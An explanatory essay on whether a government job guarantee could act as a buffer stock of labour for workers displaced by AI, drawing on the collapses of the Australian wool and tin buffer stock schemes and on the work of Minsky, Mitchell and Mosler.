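# A government job guarantee as a buffer stock for workers displaced by AI

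## What a job guarantee, a buffer stock and AI displacement are

A job guarantee is a standing public offer of a job, at a set wage, to anyone willing to work. Precedents include the Works Progress Administration, which put millions of Americans to work on public projects in the 1930s, and a 2005 Indian law that promised rural households 100 days of paid work a year. Most current advocates belong to Modern Monetary Theory (MMT), a school of economists who argue that a government that creates its own money can always afford to hire, and that inflation is the limit on its spending. They call the people in guaranteed jobs a buffer stock of labour, by analogy with the wool or grain that a public board buys when demand is weak and sells when demand is strong.

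Advocates developed the job guarantee with recessions in mind, but in late 2026 AI has brought it new attention. AI has not yet caused widespread unemployment (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*), but members of Congress are preparing for it with plans that range from longer unemployment benefits to a tax on AI tokens, the units of text that AI models process (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). One bill would test a job guarantee in up to 15 high-unemployment areas (Office of Sen. Cory Booker, 2026, *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*).

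### The offer

Pavlina Tcherneva's *The Job Guarantee* (2018) sets out a detailed plan for the United States. Anyone of legal working age may apply, including people who already have a part-time or badly paid job, and applicants don't have to prove poverty or explain how their last job ended. The federal government pays for the programme, while towns, nonprofits and cooperatives run the projects and act as the legal employer. Private firms take part only through some apprenticeships. Applicants go to the local unemployment office, which keeps a list of projects ready to take people, such as clearing vacant lots, flood control, insulating homes, after-school programmes and help for the elderly. The plan does not rely on large construction projects, because they are hard to start and stop with the business cycle and many unemployed people lack the skills for them. The jobs pay $15 an hour plus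 benefits, with part-time hours available and no limit on how long a person may stay. Someone who has just lost a job can draw unemployment insurance first and take a guaranteed job when it runs out.

Under a job guarantee, the government fixes the wage and the number of people hired varies, which economists call a price rule. Most jobs programmes follow a quantity rule, in which the legislature approves a fixed sum and the programme turns people away once the money runs out. To let spending rise with the number of people hired, Tcherneva modelled the funding on disaster relief, with a yearly base amount and supplements when need jumps. She expected 11 to 16 million people in the programme at launch, and a pool (the people in guaranteed jobs at a given time) of between 2 and 10 per cent of the labour force later on.

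Advocates disagree about the wage. The Australian economist William Mitchell, in *Full Employment via a Job Guarantee*, would pay the minimum wage and, in the basic version of the scheme, keep it below what private employers pay. *A counter inflationary job guarantee for the UK* (2026) sets it at £15 an hour, or £31,200 a year. A generous wage also draws in people who already have jobs. Tcherneva accepted this, and expected the pool of guaranteed workers to stay large until private employers matched the offer.

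### Near relatives

A city that needs forty librarians hires forty, but under a job guarantee the number of applicants determines the number of jobs, and administrators have to find useful work for everyone who applies. The 2018 blueprint tried to keep guaranteed jobs separate from ordinary public employment through rules. A library could not dismiss its librarians and rehire them through the programme, and a school district should move a teacher's aide who proved indispensable onto its regular payroll.

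Eight years later, Tcherneva (2026) dropped that distinction in *After the Wreckage*, writing that "a job is a job". She argued that programmes in India, France, South Africa and Argentina had blurred the line in practice, and that American public agencies had lost so many staff that the guarantee should help to rebuild them. She still valued the buffer stock but thought that framing "no longer sufficient". Her revision weakens the analogy, because a buffer has to shrink when private employers want people back, and a clinic or a nursing home cannot close every time that happens.

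Temporary public works resemble a job guarantee, but they usually give no right to a place. *Public Works Programs* (Alik-Lagrange and Imbert, 2025) defines them as government employment on small infrastructure projects to support the income of the poor, and cites a World Bank count that found them in 94 countries. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, distinguishes them from guarantees in *The role of public employment programmes and employment guarantee schemes* (2020). In the purest form of guarantee, it says, the state has a legal duty to employ any citizen who asks, at a minimum wage. Many public works also limit how long people can stay; a scheme in Côte d'Ivoire allows six months at most. India's 2005 law falls between the two, with a legal entitlement that covers only rural households and only 100 days.

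A work requirement makes people work to keep a benefit, whereas someone who turns down a guaranteed job should lose nothing. The terms can be confusing because, as Alik-Lagrange and Imbert note, public works are also called "workfare", the usual American word for compulsory work. In *The employment guarantee as a tool in the fight against poverty* (2023), Olivier De Schutter, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, took seriously the fear that a job guarantee could turn into a work requirement. Once a government can point to a job for everybody, cutting off those who decline it becomes politically easy. De Schutter found little evidence that workfare raises employment, and wanted participation to be strictly voluntary, with a commitment not to cut unconditional support. So whether a guarantee is voluntary depends partly on what the government does to its other programmes.

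A basic income pays everyone a regular sum whether they work or not. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama on economic policy, objects in *On AI* (2026) that its Silicon Valley backers offered it as a way to live with permanently higher unemployment. He argues that the goal should be full employment. De Schutter sees no need to choose between a basic income and a job guarantee, because a guaranteed job doesn't help people whose unpaid care of children or relatives keeps them from taking one.

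### A buffer stock of grain

A buffer stock is a reserve that an authority adds to when demand is weak and draws down when demand is strong, to steady a price. Suppose a grain board offers to buy any wheat at a floor price of $200 a tonne and to sell from its stores whenever the market price passes $240. After a bumper harvest that would otherwise push the price down to $150, farmers sell to the board instead, so no miller can buy for much less than $200. When a drought later pushes the price past $240, the board sells wheat from its stores and the rise slows. This works as long as the board has money to buy with and grain to sell, which in practice requires gluts and shortages to roughly cancel out.

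Mitchell traces his job guarantee proposal to a buffer stock scheme, the floor price the Australian government set for wool in 1970. Under a job guarantee, the government "buys (hires) the surplus labor" (Tcherneva 2018) at the guaranteed wage, and private employers hire workers out of this pool by offering higher pay.

### Three ways to be out of work

Whether a pool of guaranteed jobs behaves like a grain store depends on why people are in it. Consider three invented workers.

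Amina, a nurse, leaves one hospital and starts at another five weeks later. Her unemployment is frictional, meaning that vacancies exist but finding the right one takes time. She may never need a guaranteed job.

Suppose Tom fits kitchens. His firm lets him go when house-building slumps, then calls him back eighteen months later when builders are busy again. His unemployment is cyclical because it came from a temporary fall in demand for kitchens, and his skill kept its value.

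Ruth translated insurance claims at $40 an hour. Her agency now runs the claims through a program and keeps one editor to check them. Insurers handle more claims than ever, but no agency is hiring translators. Economists usually call lasting unemployment like hers structural, because a general recovery will not bring the job back.

Tom enters the pool in the slump and leaves it in the boom, like grain in a buffer stock, but Ruth enters and stays unless she retrains or finds work in another occupation that uses her existing skills.

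People can move from one category to another. Tcherneva pointed out in 2018 that many people who lose their jobs in a recession struggle to find work in the recovery and become long-term unemployed. De Schutter cites an estimate in which the chance of finding work falls from 0.3 in the first week of unemployment to 0.08 after eight weeks and 0.02 after a year. Some of that decline must occur because the people who are easiest to hire find work first, but employers also mistrust long gaps in employment. A guarantee that hired Tom quickly might keep him from becoming long-term unemployed. Ruth's employment gap is a smaller problem for her than the software that does her old work.

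### Displacement

Ruth was displaced, meaning she lost her job because a machine or program now does the work. In a recession, a firm needs fewer workers because it sells less, and it would want them back if orders recovered. A firm that displaces workers may be selling more than before. Extra government spending can therefore fairly directly restore a job lost to a recession, like Tom's, but for Ruth it can at best create demand for some other kind of work.

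Teddy Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them, and still serves as many customers. Tawil also cites the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread.

Losing a job this way need not lead to lasting unemployment. According to Tawil, 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. It is hard to predict which occupations will suffer. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who did similar routine work forty years ago and both seemed likely to be replaced by computers. The outcomes for the two occupations differed, and Autor and Thompson conclude that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as eliminate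 some jobs.

The pessimists reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left other work for people to do. The AI company Anthropic refers to a "general substitute for human labor" in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), and a technology that fit that description would compete for the new jobs too. How much displacement becomes lasting unemployment therefore depends on how fast AI spreads and whether it creates work that it cannot do itself. Tawil finds that forecasters disagree most on these two questions.

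AI displacement is hard to measure because firms have reasons to misreport it. Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026 and gave a pivot to AI as the reason. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that critics called such announcements "AI washing", a flattering excuse for layoffs caused by overhiring. If a benefit were reserved for workers displaced by AI, officials would have to decide case by case whether AI was the cause. A job guarantee avoids this problem because it hires Tom and Ruth on the same terms, whether or not AI displaced them.

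### Wages, the labour share and the NAIRU

A nominal wage is the amount of money a worker is paid, and a real wage is what that money can buy. A government that guarantees $15 an hour is setting a nominal wage. If prices rise by 10 per cent and the wage stays the same, a worker in the pool can buy only what $13.64 bought before, so the government has to raise the wage from time to time if it wants to protect living standards. Tcherneva complains in her 2026 paper that price increases cancelled out the small nominal pay rises Americans received after the pandemic.

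The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60. If new machines lift income to 120 while total pay stays at 60, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. Tcherneva writes that the American share has fallen to historic lows. A guaranteed wage sets a minimum for each hour of work, and that minimum is compatible with almost any labour share.

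The NAIRU, or non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment, is the unemployment rate at which inflation is thought to be stable. In theory, when few people are looking for work, employers outbid one another for staff, firms pass the higher pay on in their prices, and workers ask for more to keep up. When many people are looking, pay and prices rise more slowly. Economists have to estimate the NAIRU because nobody can observe it directly. A central bank guided by the estimate raises interest rates when unemployment falls too far below it.

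MMT economists say such a central bank already keeps, in effect, a buffer stock of unemployed people. In 2018 Tcherneva described the choice as one between a buffer stock of the unemployed and a buffer stock of the employed. Mitchell replaces the NAIRU with his own measure, the NAIBER, which is based on the size of the employed buffer stock. De Schutter doubts the whole idea of the NAIRU, partly because inflation and unemployment were "largely disconnected" in richer countries between 2000 and 2019. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a central bank that held inflation steady would produce the same pattern.

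### Two tests

A job guarantee can absorb the workers AI displaces only if it offers a job to all who want one, on terms they will accept, for as long as private employers do not want them back, which could be the rest of their working lives.

A grain board steadies the price of grain because farmers' incomes depend on it. A job guarantee steadies the nominal wage at the bottom of the labour market, which may not be the right target. Displaced workers may care more about the income they used to have, and a government may care more about inflation or the labour share.

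A scheme can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the job centre finds Ruth a job helping in a school the week after her agency lets her go. She can work there for as long as she likes at the wage the government promised, but her hourly pay has fallen by more than 60 per cent.

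## How commodity buffer stocks hold a price, and why they have collapsed

A buffer stock board buys grain at its floor price with money from a fund or money it borrows against the grain. It then pays for storage, insurance and interest until the market price rises to the ceiling, the higher price at which it sells.

### The rule with numbers

Suppose a country's buyers take 200 tonnes of grain a year, less one tonne for each dollar of the price per tonne. They buy 100 tonnes at $100 a tonne and 110 tonnes at $90. The harvest averages 100 tonnes, so $100 clears the market in an average year. The board decides to hold the price there by setting both its floor and its ceiling at $100.

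A harvest of 110 tonnes would push the price down to $90 if it all reached the market. The board buys 10 tonnes for $1,000, which leaves 100 tonnes for other buyers and keeps the price at $100. The next year a drought cuts the harvest to 90 tonnes, which would push the price up to $110. The board sells its 10 tonnes, which keeps the price at $100 and earns back its $1,000. It has lost only a year's storage and interest.

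A board that wants to cover those costs can set its buying price below its selling price. With a floor of $95 and a ceiling of $105, it would buy 5 tonnes after the good harvest and sell them after the bad one, earning $50, but growers and millers would have to accept a price that moves by $10.

Now suppose that buyers find a substitute for grain, and demand falls permanently to 180 tonnes minus one tonne for each dollar of the price. At $100 a tonne, they take only 80 tonnes of an average 100-tonne harvest, so the board buys the other 20 tonnes every year. After five years it holds 100 tonnes, which cost $10,000 before storage and interest. Without the board, the price would have settled at $80.

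The board can't get $8,000 for the stock either, because selling it adds to supply. If the board gives up and sells 20 tonnes a year, buyers have to take 120 tonnes a year, the price drops to $60, and the board recovers $6,000 over five years. Growers, whom the scheme was meant to protect, get $60 a tonne in those years instead of the $80 they would have got without it.

Cutting the price to $80 after one year would have limited the loss to a few hundred dollars. But the store also fills up after a run of good harvests, so the manager can't tell from the stock alone whether the cause will pass, and has to guess. Meanwhile growers who are sure of $100 have no reason to plant less. The droughts and bumper crops resemble the building slump in which Tom lost his job, and the substitute resembles the program that took over Ruth's translations.

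### Townsend's proof

*The Eventual Failure of Price Fixing Schemes* (Townsend, 1977) proves that a board will eventually fail even if it picks the right price and never faces a lasting change in demand. The model economy has two goods and no production. In each period people receive random amounts of both goods. The averages never change, and a good year doesn't make the next one more likely to be good or bad. Both goods can be stored for free without spoiling. The government fixes the price of one good in terms of the other by offering to swap them in either direction out of its own stocks.

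Townsend showed that, for any fixed price and any starting stocks, the government runs out of one of the goods in finite time with probability one. Even at the most favourable price, the one that would balance supply and demand if every period were average, people want roughly average quantities of both goods whatever the harvest, so the government's stock has to absorb the variation in harvests. Private stores don't help much, because each person's savings stay below a fixed limit.

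The government's stock therefore follows a random walk without drift, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on a fair coin, and it eventually reaches every level, including zero. At any other price, people want more of the underpriced good than harvests supply on average, so the stock of that good drifts down until it runs out.

Chance alone can empty quite a large store. If the harvest in the grain example is equally likely to be 110 or 90 tonnes each year, and the board starts with 50 tonnes, the store has a 33 per cent chance of running empty at some point within 25 years and a 62 per cent chance within a century. Doubling the initial stock to 100 tonnes cuts those chances to 4 and 32 per cent. A bigger store is likely to last longer, but its chance of running empty still climbs towards certainty if the scheme runs for long enough.

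Failure can take a very long time. Townsend acknowledged that the expected time to failure might be infinite, since a few extremely lucky runs pull up the average, and replied that failure is still certain. He was right mathematically, but a scheme that held for eighty years would have been a success for nearly everyone who lived under it. His theorem also assumes that the government never changes the price, so it doesn't apply to a board that lowers its floor as the store fills.

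The government in the model also pays with a limited supply of goods. A government that bought grain with currency it issued could not run out of money to buy it, but it could still run out of grain to sell.

### Speculative attack

In *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack*, Salant (1980) examined what traders would do as the store ran low, which Townsend had not considered. He began with a good that can't be replenished. Suppose the government sells oil from a fixed stock at $100 a barrel. The stock shrinks every year, and on the day it runs out the price jumps to, say, $150. Anyone who bought a barrel the day before makes $50 overnight.

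Speculators can see this coming, so they buy the day before. That empties the store a day early, which makes it profitable to buy earlier still, and so on. The process stops at a remaining stock so large that the price would no longer jump if private owners held it. They would sell it gradually, at a price that starts at $100 and rises no faster than the rate of interest. When the government's stock falls to that level, speculators buy all of it at once.

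Salant's speculators hold nothing until then, because a barrel that stays at $100 earns no return. To outsiders, the buffer stock looks ample and then vanishes in a day, but the speculators are acting on correct forecasts, not panicking.

When harvests vary at random, a good one can lift the stock away from the danger level, so an attack depends partly on luck and partly on the official price. Salant found that if people consume at least the average harvest at that price, an attack is virtually certain however large the initial stock. Wenocur and Salant (1981), in *Recurrence of a modified random walk and its application to an economic model*, showed that when consumption equals the average harvest, both attacks and periods when the board has no money left to support the price floor recur without end.

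Salant's main historical case is gold. The United States held its price at $35 an ounce from 1934 to 1968 while other prices rose, so gold became cheaper in real terms and the official stock dwindled. In 1968 speculators attacked, and the government stopped selling to keep what remained. In Slate (1997), the economist Paul Krugman traced the standard theory of currency crises to Salant and Dale Henderson's 1970s analysis of gold. A central bank that defends an exchange rate with limited reserves is in much the same position as the US government was in 1968.

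Salant did not blame the speculators, because officials who keep selling at the old price until the stock runs out force consumers to cut back suddenly, whereas private owners raise the price gradually, giving people time to adjust. In his model, the scheme also makes the owners of the resource richer from the day it starts, which he thought explained why such schemes get political support.

In a speculative attack, speculators buy up the board's goods. The boards in the two best-known collapses of the 1980s and 1990s, wool and tin, had plenty of goods but ran out of money.

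### Australian wool, 1970 to 1991

The Australian wool scheme, which gave Mitchell the idea for his job guarantee, had its origins in the two world wars. Britain bought all of Australia's wool during each war and later sold the surplus at a profit, which it shared with growers. Abbott and Merrett, in *Was It Possible to Stabilise the Price of Wool*, put the growers' share at £30.2 million after the first war and £62.3 million after the second. Many growers concluded that a central board could prop up prices in peacetime, but majorities voted against the idea in 1951 and 1965. The government set up a wool commission anyway when prices sank at the end of the 1960s.

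At first the commission could vary its reserve price. In September 1974 the government replaced this with a firm floor of 250 cents a kilogram, and growers paid a levy of 5 per cent of their sales into a fund to support it. The Australian Wool Corporation, the statutory body that now ran the scheme, bought 1.4 million more bales than it sold in the first season. Prices recovered, and by 1981 it had sold most of those bales. Its stockpile grew again in the early 1980s and was gone by 1988. *Counting the Cost*, by Abbott and Merrett, compiles the scheme's accounts.

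| Year to June | Floor price (cents per kg) | Spent on wool (A$ million) | Bales in store at end of year | Net debt (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 250 | 337 | 1,616,000 | 288 |
| 1981 | 365 | 14 | 188,000 | −429 |
| 1984 | 470 | 616 | 1,234,000 | −176 |
| 1987 | 508 | 241 | 382,000 | −309 |
| 1988 | 645 | 6 | 9,000 | −55 |
| 1989 | 870 | 178 | 188,000 | −207 |
| 1990 | 870, then 700 | 2,590 | 3,065,000 | 1,157 |
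| 1991 | 700 | 3,174 | 4,619,000 | 2,444 |

A negative figure in the last column means the corporation had more cash than debt, as it did for most of the 1980s. This probably contributed to what followed.

Until 1987 the minister for primary industry set the floor price, after hearing from government economists and the industry. The Wool Marketing Act of that year gave the decision to the corporation and the Wool Council, which represented growers, and left the minister a say only when the two disagreed. The government wanted the corporation to behave more like a business. But growers' representatives made up most of its board, so growers now decided what the scheme would pay for their wool.

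Wool prices were booming at the time, partly because the Australian dollar had fallen since the government floated it in 1983, so the same price in US dollars was worth more in Australian dollars. The industry believed its own promotion had raised prices permanently, and in two years it raised the floor from 508 to 870 cents.

Bob Richardson, an economist who advised the corporation at the time, described in *The politics and economics of wool marketing, 1950–2000* (2001) how its board rejected warnings from the corporation's own economists. In 1984 they advised slowing the yearly increases, and the board refused. In 1989 they forecast that production would rise by 5 per cent, and the board rejected the figure as too high. Production rose by 19 per cent, to a record.

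Richardson recalls unpublished work suggesting that wool could hold its market share at about three times the price of synthetic fibre. The new floor kept wool at five to seven times the price of synthetics in the main textile countries, and mills turned to synthetics and cotton. Demand from China and the Soviet Union also fell sharply, which nobody running the scheme had foreseen. This resembles the grain example after the substitute arrives, except that the wool board raised its price just before demand fell.

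The floor was a list of prices for different grades, since wool differs in fineness, length and condition. The trade described these differences using the "Australian Type", which McWhirter (2007), in *Buying and consignment preparation of Australian wool*, traces to the years after auctions resumed in 1946. The corporation had to guess what each grade was worth relative to the others, and whatever it overpriced ended up in its warehouses. According to Richardson, the 1974–75 stockpile contained a large share of very fine wool, while the 1989–91 stockpile leaned towards the middle grades.

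He also notes that the corporation paid the same price for a given type at every selling centre, though market prices differed between centres. As a result, it bought more in Fremantle, Launceston and Brisbane, which in effect disadvantaged sellers elsewhere. It never announced a ceiling price, so mills could not tell when it would release its stock.

Abbott (2013) reports in *Market support schemes and their interaction* that the corporation bought more than half of all the wool on offer over eighteen months. It spent its $1.8 billion fund and then borrowed. In May 1990 the government agreed to guarantee the debt on condition that the floor price came down to 700 cents. That was still too high, and the stockpile kept growing. On 11 February 1991 the government ended the scheme, and the price fell overnight from 700 cents to 430.

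Authors disagree about how far the government encouraged this. Abbott and Merrett argue that a government guarantee tempted the corporation to set bolder prices, but Abbott, writing alone, found no formal guarantee before May 1990. Lenders may have assumed that the government would pay. *The liberalisation of the Australian wool industry* (2020) reports that the government itself feared it was liable.

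Bardsley (1994), in *The Collapse of the Australian Wool Reserve Price Scheme*, used the mathematics of financial options to explain why the industry chose policies that destroyed its own scheme. The holder of an option gains if prices move one way and can let it expire if they move the other. A grower who collects a high floor price while it lasts, and bears only part of the debt afterwards, is in a similar position.

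The last bale left the stockpile in 2001. Abbott and Merrett put the scheme's direct cost at $3.6 billion, just over half of which was the difference between what the authorities paid for wool and what they sold it for. They also found that wool did not sell consistently above 870 cents until the 2010s, so defending that price would have meant stockpiling for another twenty years. A floor of 508 or 645 cents would probably have held. The collapse therefore owed less to the bad luck Townsend describes than to a price set far above what buyers would pay, by people with a strong interest in keeping it high.

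### Tin

Under the International Tin Agreement, governments of producing and consuming countries ran a joint buffer stock from the 1950s. Observers widely called the agreement the most successful of its kind, but on 24 October 1985 the buffer stock's manager ran out of money. McFadden (1986), in *The Collapse of Tin*, puts the buffer stock's borrowing at over £900 million and reports that the market price of tin fell by half.

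Most of that sum was for purchase contracts rather than bank loans. The news bulletin SUNS (1987) listed about £340 million owed to banks and contracts to buy another 63,504 tonnes at an average of £8,900 a tonne, which comes to about £565 million. The buffer stock already held a similar tonnage.

The agreement's floor price had not risen since 1982. But member governments had set it in Malaysian dollars, which rose with the US dollar, so the manager had to keep pushing up the price in London, where tin traded in pounds. The high price encouraged mining in Brazil and China, which had not joined, and smuggling out of member countries to avoid the export limits.

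The manager had also sold large amounts of tin for later delivery at whatever the price would then be. Any cut in the floor would have caused losses on those sales, so, as with wool, the people best placed to lower the price had reasons not to. According to Hansard's *Tin industry*, the British government told Parliament that member governments had not known about the sales.

Rescue talks ended in March 1986 when Indonesia and Thailand declined to contribute, and banks and metal brokers took the losses. According to McFadden, the collapse made banks doubt that governments would stand behind other buffer stocks, and they refused to accept stored rubber as security for loans to the rubber agreement.

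### Money backed by stored goods

Both boards depended on lenders. In *Storage and Stability* (1937), Benjamin Graham, better known as an investor, had proposed a buffer stock that would not need them. The government would buy a fixed bundle of some two dozen basic commodities with newly issued money.

If the official price of the bundle is $100 and its market price falls below that in a slump, traders assemble bundles, deliver them to the warehouse and receive $100 in new notes for each. When the market price rises above $100, they hand in notes and take bundles out. The money supply therefore grows in slumps and shrinks in booms, and the warehouse can always pay because it pays in newly issued currency.

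Graham's scheme fixes only the price of the whole bundle. If mills abandon wool for synthetics, wool can become cheaper while other goods in the bundle become more expensive, so the warehouse doesn't end up with a stockpile of wool alone. The scheme can still accumulate bundles for years if demand for raw materials as a whole falls behind supply, but it is much less vulnerable to the kind of mistake that ruined the wool corporation.

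Keynes favoured buffer stocks but distrusted proposals to tie currencies to them. The Spectator (1968) recalled his objection to the interwar output quotas, which shrank world trade and so led to further cuts. In a 1942 Treasury memorandum he called for an international "ever-normal granary" with separate stocks of the main raw materials. In a 1943 exchange with Friedrich Hayek he argued that tying currencies to a bundle of goods would repeat the fault of the gold standard. A country whose wages had risen too fast for the fixed standard would have to lower them, which in practice meant unemployment.

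In his 1951 article *Commodity-Reserve Currency*, Milton Friedman objected mainly to the cost of Graham's plan, because each new note requires more goods in storage, while paper money does the same job for almost nothing. Suppose people hold money worth half a year's national income, and the economy grows by 4 per cent a year with steady prices. The money stock then has to grow by 4 per cent as well, so goods worth 2 per cent of national income go into warehouses every year, and most never come out.

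Friedman granted that a physical backing can restrain a government from printing too much money. He doubted that a bundle of wheat, copper and cotton would inspire the loyalty people felt towards gold, and without that loyalty a government under pressure would drop the rule. No country has adopted the plan.

### When a buffer lasts

At the end of the Second World War, Britain held 10.4 million bales of wool, about a year's world production and much more than the Australian corporation ever accumulated. Delegates who met in London in 1945 expected the sale to take 13 years. It took six and made a profit, because the war had caused the surplus by cutting off the mills of continental Europe and Japan, and buyers came back once the war ended. The grain board in the example likewise survives only if whatever fills its store reverses before the board runs out of money.

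How long a board can wait depends on who finances it. New Zealand ran a wool scheme from 1952. In 1966, under pressure from farmers, its commission raised the floor just as demand fell, and it had to buy about 35 per cent of the wool at auction. By November 1967 it had spent its funds. The country's central bank lent it more, prices eventually recovered, and by 1973 the commission had sold the stock. The tin manager's commercial creditors would not wait that long. But even a patient lender would not have saved the 870-cent floor for Australian wool, because the price took two decades to recover.

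New Zealand raised its floor at the wrong moment even though a minister had to approve it, which suggests that Australia's 1987 law is not solely to blame. Sellers always like a higher floor, but a board that follows prices up must also be willing to follow them down, and must not mistake a boom for the new normal. Abbott and Merrett cite research on storage that found commodity prices tend to have "long flat bottoms punctuated by occasional sharp peaks". A floor based on the peak years will therefore be too high most of the time.

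A scheme cannot hold even a sensible price if too much of the supply lies outside it. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concluded that such agreements must set realistic prices and cover a high proportion of output. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* supports this with a century of cases. Coffee producers held up prices with export quotas until Viet Nam became a major exporter, and their agreement collapsed in 1989. Nearly all the other agreements ended too, including cocoa in 1993 and rubber in 1999. While the agreements lasted, prices were steadier for tin and wheat but less steady for sugar. Substitutes do the same damage as outside producers, because a wool board, for example, could not have brought polyester makers into its scheme.

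Managers can make a scheme safer by moving the price floor and ceiling further apart, since the board then buys and sells less often. Salant pointed out that an infinitely wide gap would prevent any attack, but the result would be a free market. A board therefore has to choose how much price stability to give up for safety, and one that holds a single fixed price, as in the grain example, gives up none.

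## The argument for a job guarantee as a buffer stock of labour

A job guarantee fixes a single wage. Fixing a single price is the riskiest way to run a buffer stock of grain or wool, but the designers of the job guarantee thought a government could do it safely with labour, partly because workers differ from commodities and partly because the government pays them in money it issues. They developed the argument in the United States and Australia between the 1960s and the 1990s.

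### Minsky's employer of last resort

Hyman Minsky, an American economist best known for his theory of financial crises, criticised President Johnson's War on Poverty for relying heavily on education and training. If ten people compete for eight jobs, training one of the two who miss out may help that person get a job, but two people will still be unemployed. The Levy Economics Institute's *Minsky on the War on Poverty* quotes him as writing that such an approach could only "spread poverty more fairly". He wanted the government to create jobs as well, "taking people as they are".

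Minsky's former student L. Randall Wray (2009), in *The Social and Economic Importance of Full Employment*, dates the proposal to 1965. Minsky called the government an employer of last resort, echoing the central bank's role as lender of last resort in a banking panic. In a 1986 book, which Wray quotes in *Government as Employer of Last Resort*, Minsky called for an "infinitely elastic demand for labor at a floor or minimum wage", meaning that some employer must stand ready to hire any number of people at a set wage. A private firm stops hiring when another worker would no longer add to its profit, so Minsky concluded that only the government could make this offer.

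### What Mitchell took from wool

Mitchell had the idea of a buffer stock of labour in 1978, as a fourth-year student in Melbourne, during lectures on the Australian wool scheme. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Inflation and Unemployment*, Mitchell (1999) recalls seeing that the floor price created full employment for wool, since every bale had a buyer. Economists complained that the floor distorted the market price and kept growers producing wool that fewer mills wanted.

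Mitchell thought a job guarantee could avoid both problems of the wool scheme by what he called "reverse logic". Growers lobbied for a floor price for wool as far above the market price as they could get, whereas a government buying labour would set its price below the going wage and get only the hours that nobody else wanted to buy. Mitchell and Mosler added in *Fiscal Policy and the Job Guarantee* (2002) that overproduction, the other main fault of commodity schemes, doesn't arise with labour. A high wool price makes farmers keep more sheep, but a guaranteed wage can at most draw in people who were retired, caring for relatives or working elsewhere.

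The wool scheme collapsed mainly because its floor price was far too high, so a low floor addresses the most obvious worry. But a low floor gives less protection against a lasting fall in demand, which can bring the market price down to a floor that was once well below it.

Mitchell also borrowed from Benjamin Graham, the investor who proposed a currency backed by stored commodities. Graham concluded from earlier attempts to deal with surpluses that storing them for later use generally worked, while storing them for later sale was vulnerable because it depended on rising prices. Mitchell classed the wool stockpile as storage for sale and guaranteed jobs as storage for use, because people in the pool can plant trees or help pensioners while they wait for private jobs. Unlike much of his case, this argument holds even if no private employer ever rehires these workers.

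As a student, Mitchell planned to pay for the job guarantee with a levy on incomes, modelled on the one that wool growers paid. By the time he published the full model in *The Buffer Stock Employment Model and the NAIRU* (1998), he had decided the government didn't need a levy.

### A labour standard

Warren Mosler, an American bond trader, arrived at the same proposal independently. His paper *Full Employment AND Price Stability*, on his website Mosler Economics, starts from the fact that only the government issues the dollars Americans need to pay their taxes. That makes it a monopolist, and a monopolist can set a price and let customers decide how much to buy, as an electricity company does, or set the quantity and accept whatever price results. Mosler complained that the government sets the quantity by fixing a budget and buying at market prices. To stop prices from rising, it then has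 to keep the budget small enough to leave some people out of work.

Mosler proposed a price rule under which the government would offer a job at $12,500 a year, a little more than the minimum wage at the time, to anyone who wanted one, and go on buying everything else at market prices. He guessed that 8 million people might accept, at a cost of $100 billion a year, or about half that after savings on unemployment pay, welfare and food stamps.

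Mosler modelled his proposal on the gold standard, under which a government buys and sells gold at a fixed price, so anyone with gold can always sell it. To hold the price, the government has to restrain its other spending and adjust interest rates so that people don't drain its gold reserve. Mosler replaced gold with labour, so that anyone who wants work can sell their labour to the government at a fixed wage, and called the result a "labor standard". If $12,500 buys a year's work, that wage sets the value of the dollar, and a government that raises it to $15,000 has devalued its currency.

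The British economist John Hicks had already used the phrase "labour standard" in his 1955 essay *Economic foundations of wage policy* for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which employers and unions settle wages and the monetary authorities supply enough money to support them. In Mosler's version the government fixes one wage, and the value of money follows from it.

Mosler admitted that labour is a less precise standard than gold, because workers differ. In a slump, skilled people lose their jobs and join the pool, so the same $12,500 buys better work. In a boom, employers hire the most capable people first and the quality of the pool falls.

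A labour standard also needs a currency that the government doesn't promise to exchange for anything else. Wray points out that under a gold standard a government could not safely hire millions of people in a slump, because anyone who doubted the new money could demand gold for it.

### The case, claim by claim

Mosler and Mitchell begin with the claim that unemployment reflects too little spending. Suppose firms make goods worth $100 and pay out the $100 in wages and profits. If people save $5 of it and no one else spends $5 more than they earn, firms will sell only $95 worth of goods, then cut output and lay off staff. The government can make up the $5 by running a deficit, so Mosler treats involuntary unemployment as proof that the deficit is too small.

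But not all unemployment comes from weak demand. Ruth's agency laid her off although insurers handle more claims than ever. In his own research on Australia in 1987, Mitchell attributed a rise of 2 to 3 percentage points in unemployment to structural change, though other economists put it much higher. Advocates can reply that a government that hires people directly doesn't need to know why they lost their jobs. Wray also notes that Keynes expected general stimulus to start pushing up prices at about 5 per cent unemployment, and therefore preferred spending aimed at the unemployed. These are good defences of the job guarantee, though they make Mosler's diagnosis less important than he thought.

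A government that issues its own currency can always pay the job guarantee wage by crediting a bank's account at the central bank. According to this argument, taxes exist to make people want the currency, and the government sells bonds to keep interest rates from falling to zero. California and Spain can't pay this way because neither issues the money it spends.

The Australian economist Tony Aspromourgos objected that interest rates, and probably prices, will rise if the public isn't willing to hold the extra money or bonds. Mitchell and Mosler answered that people who don't want to hold the money will spend it, which creates private jobs and shrinks the pool. This holds while firms can produce more. When they can't, the extra spending raises prices, so the dispute is over how soon the government would reach that point. Cost estimates don't settle it. Those that Mitchell cited in 1998 ranged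 from 0.06 per cent of GDP in the United States to 3.5 per cent in Australia.

The guaranteed wage is supposed to set a floor for pay without the government bidding against private employers. Everyone in the pool earns the same modest amount, so skilled workers have good reason to leave, and Wray expects the government to compete only for people with the least skill and experience.

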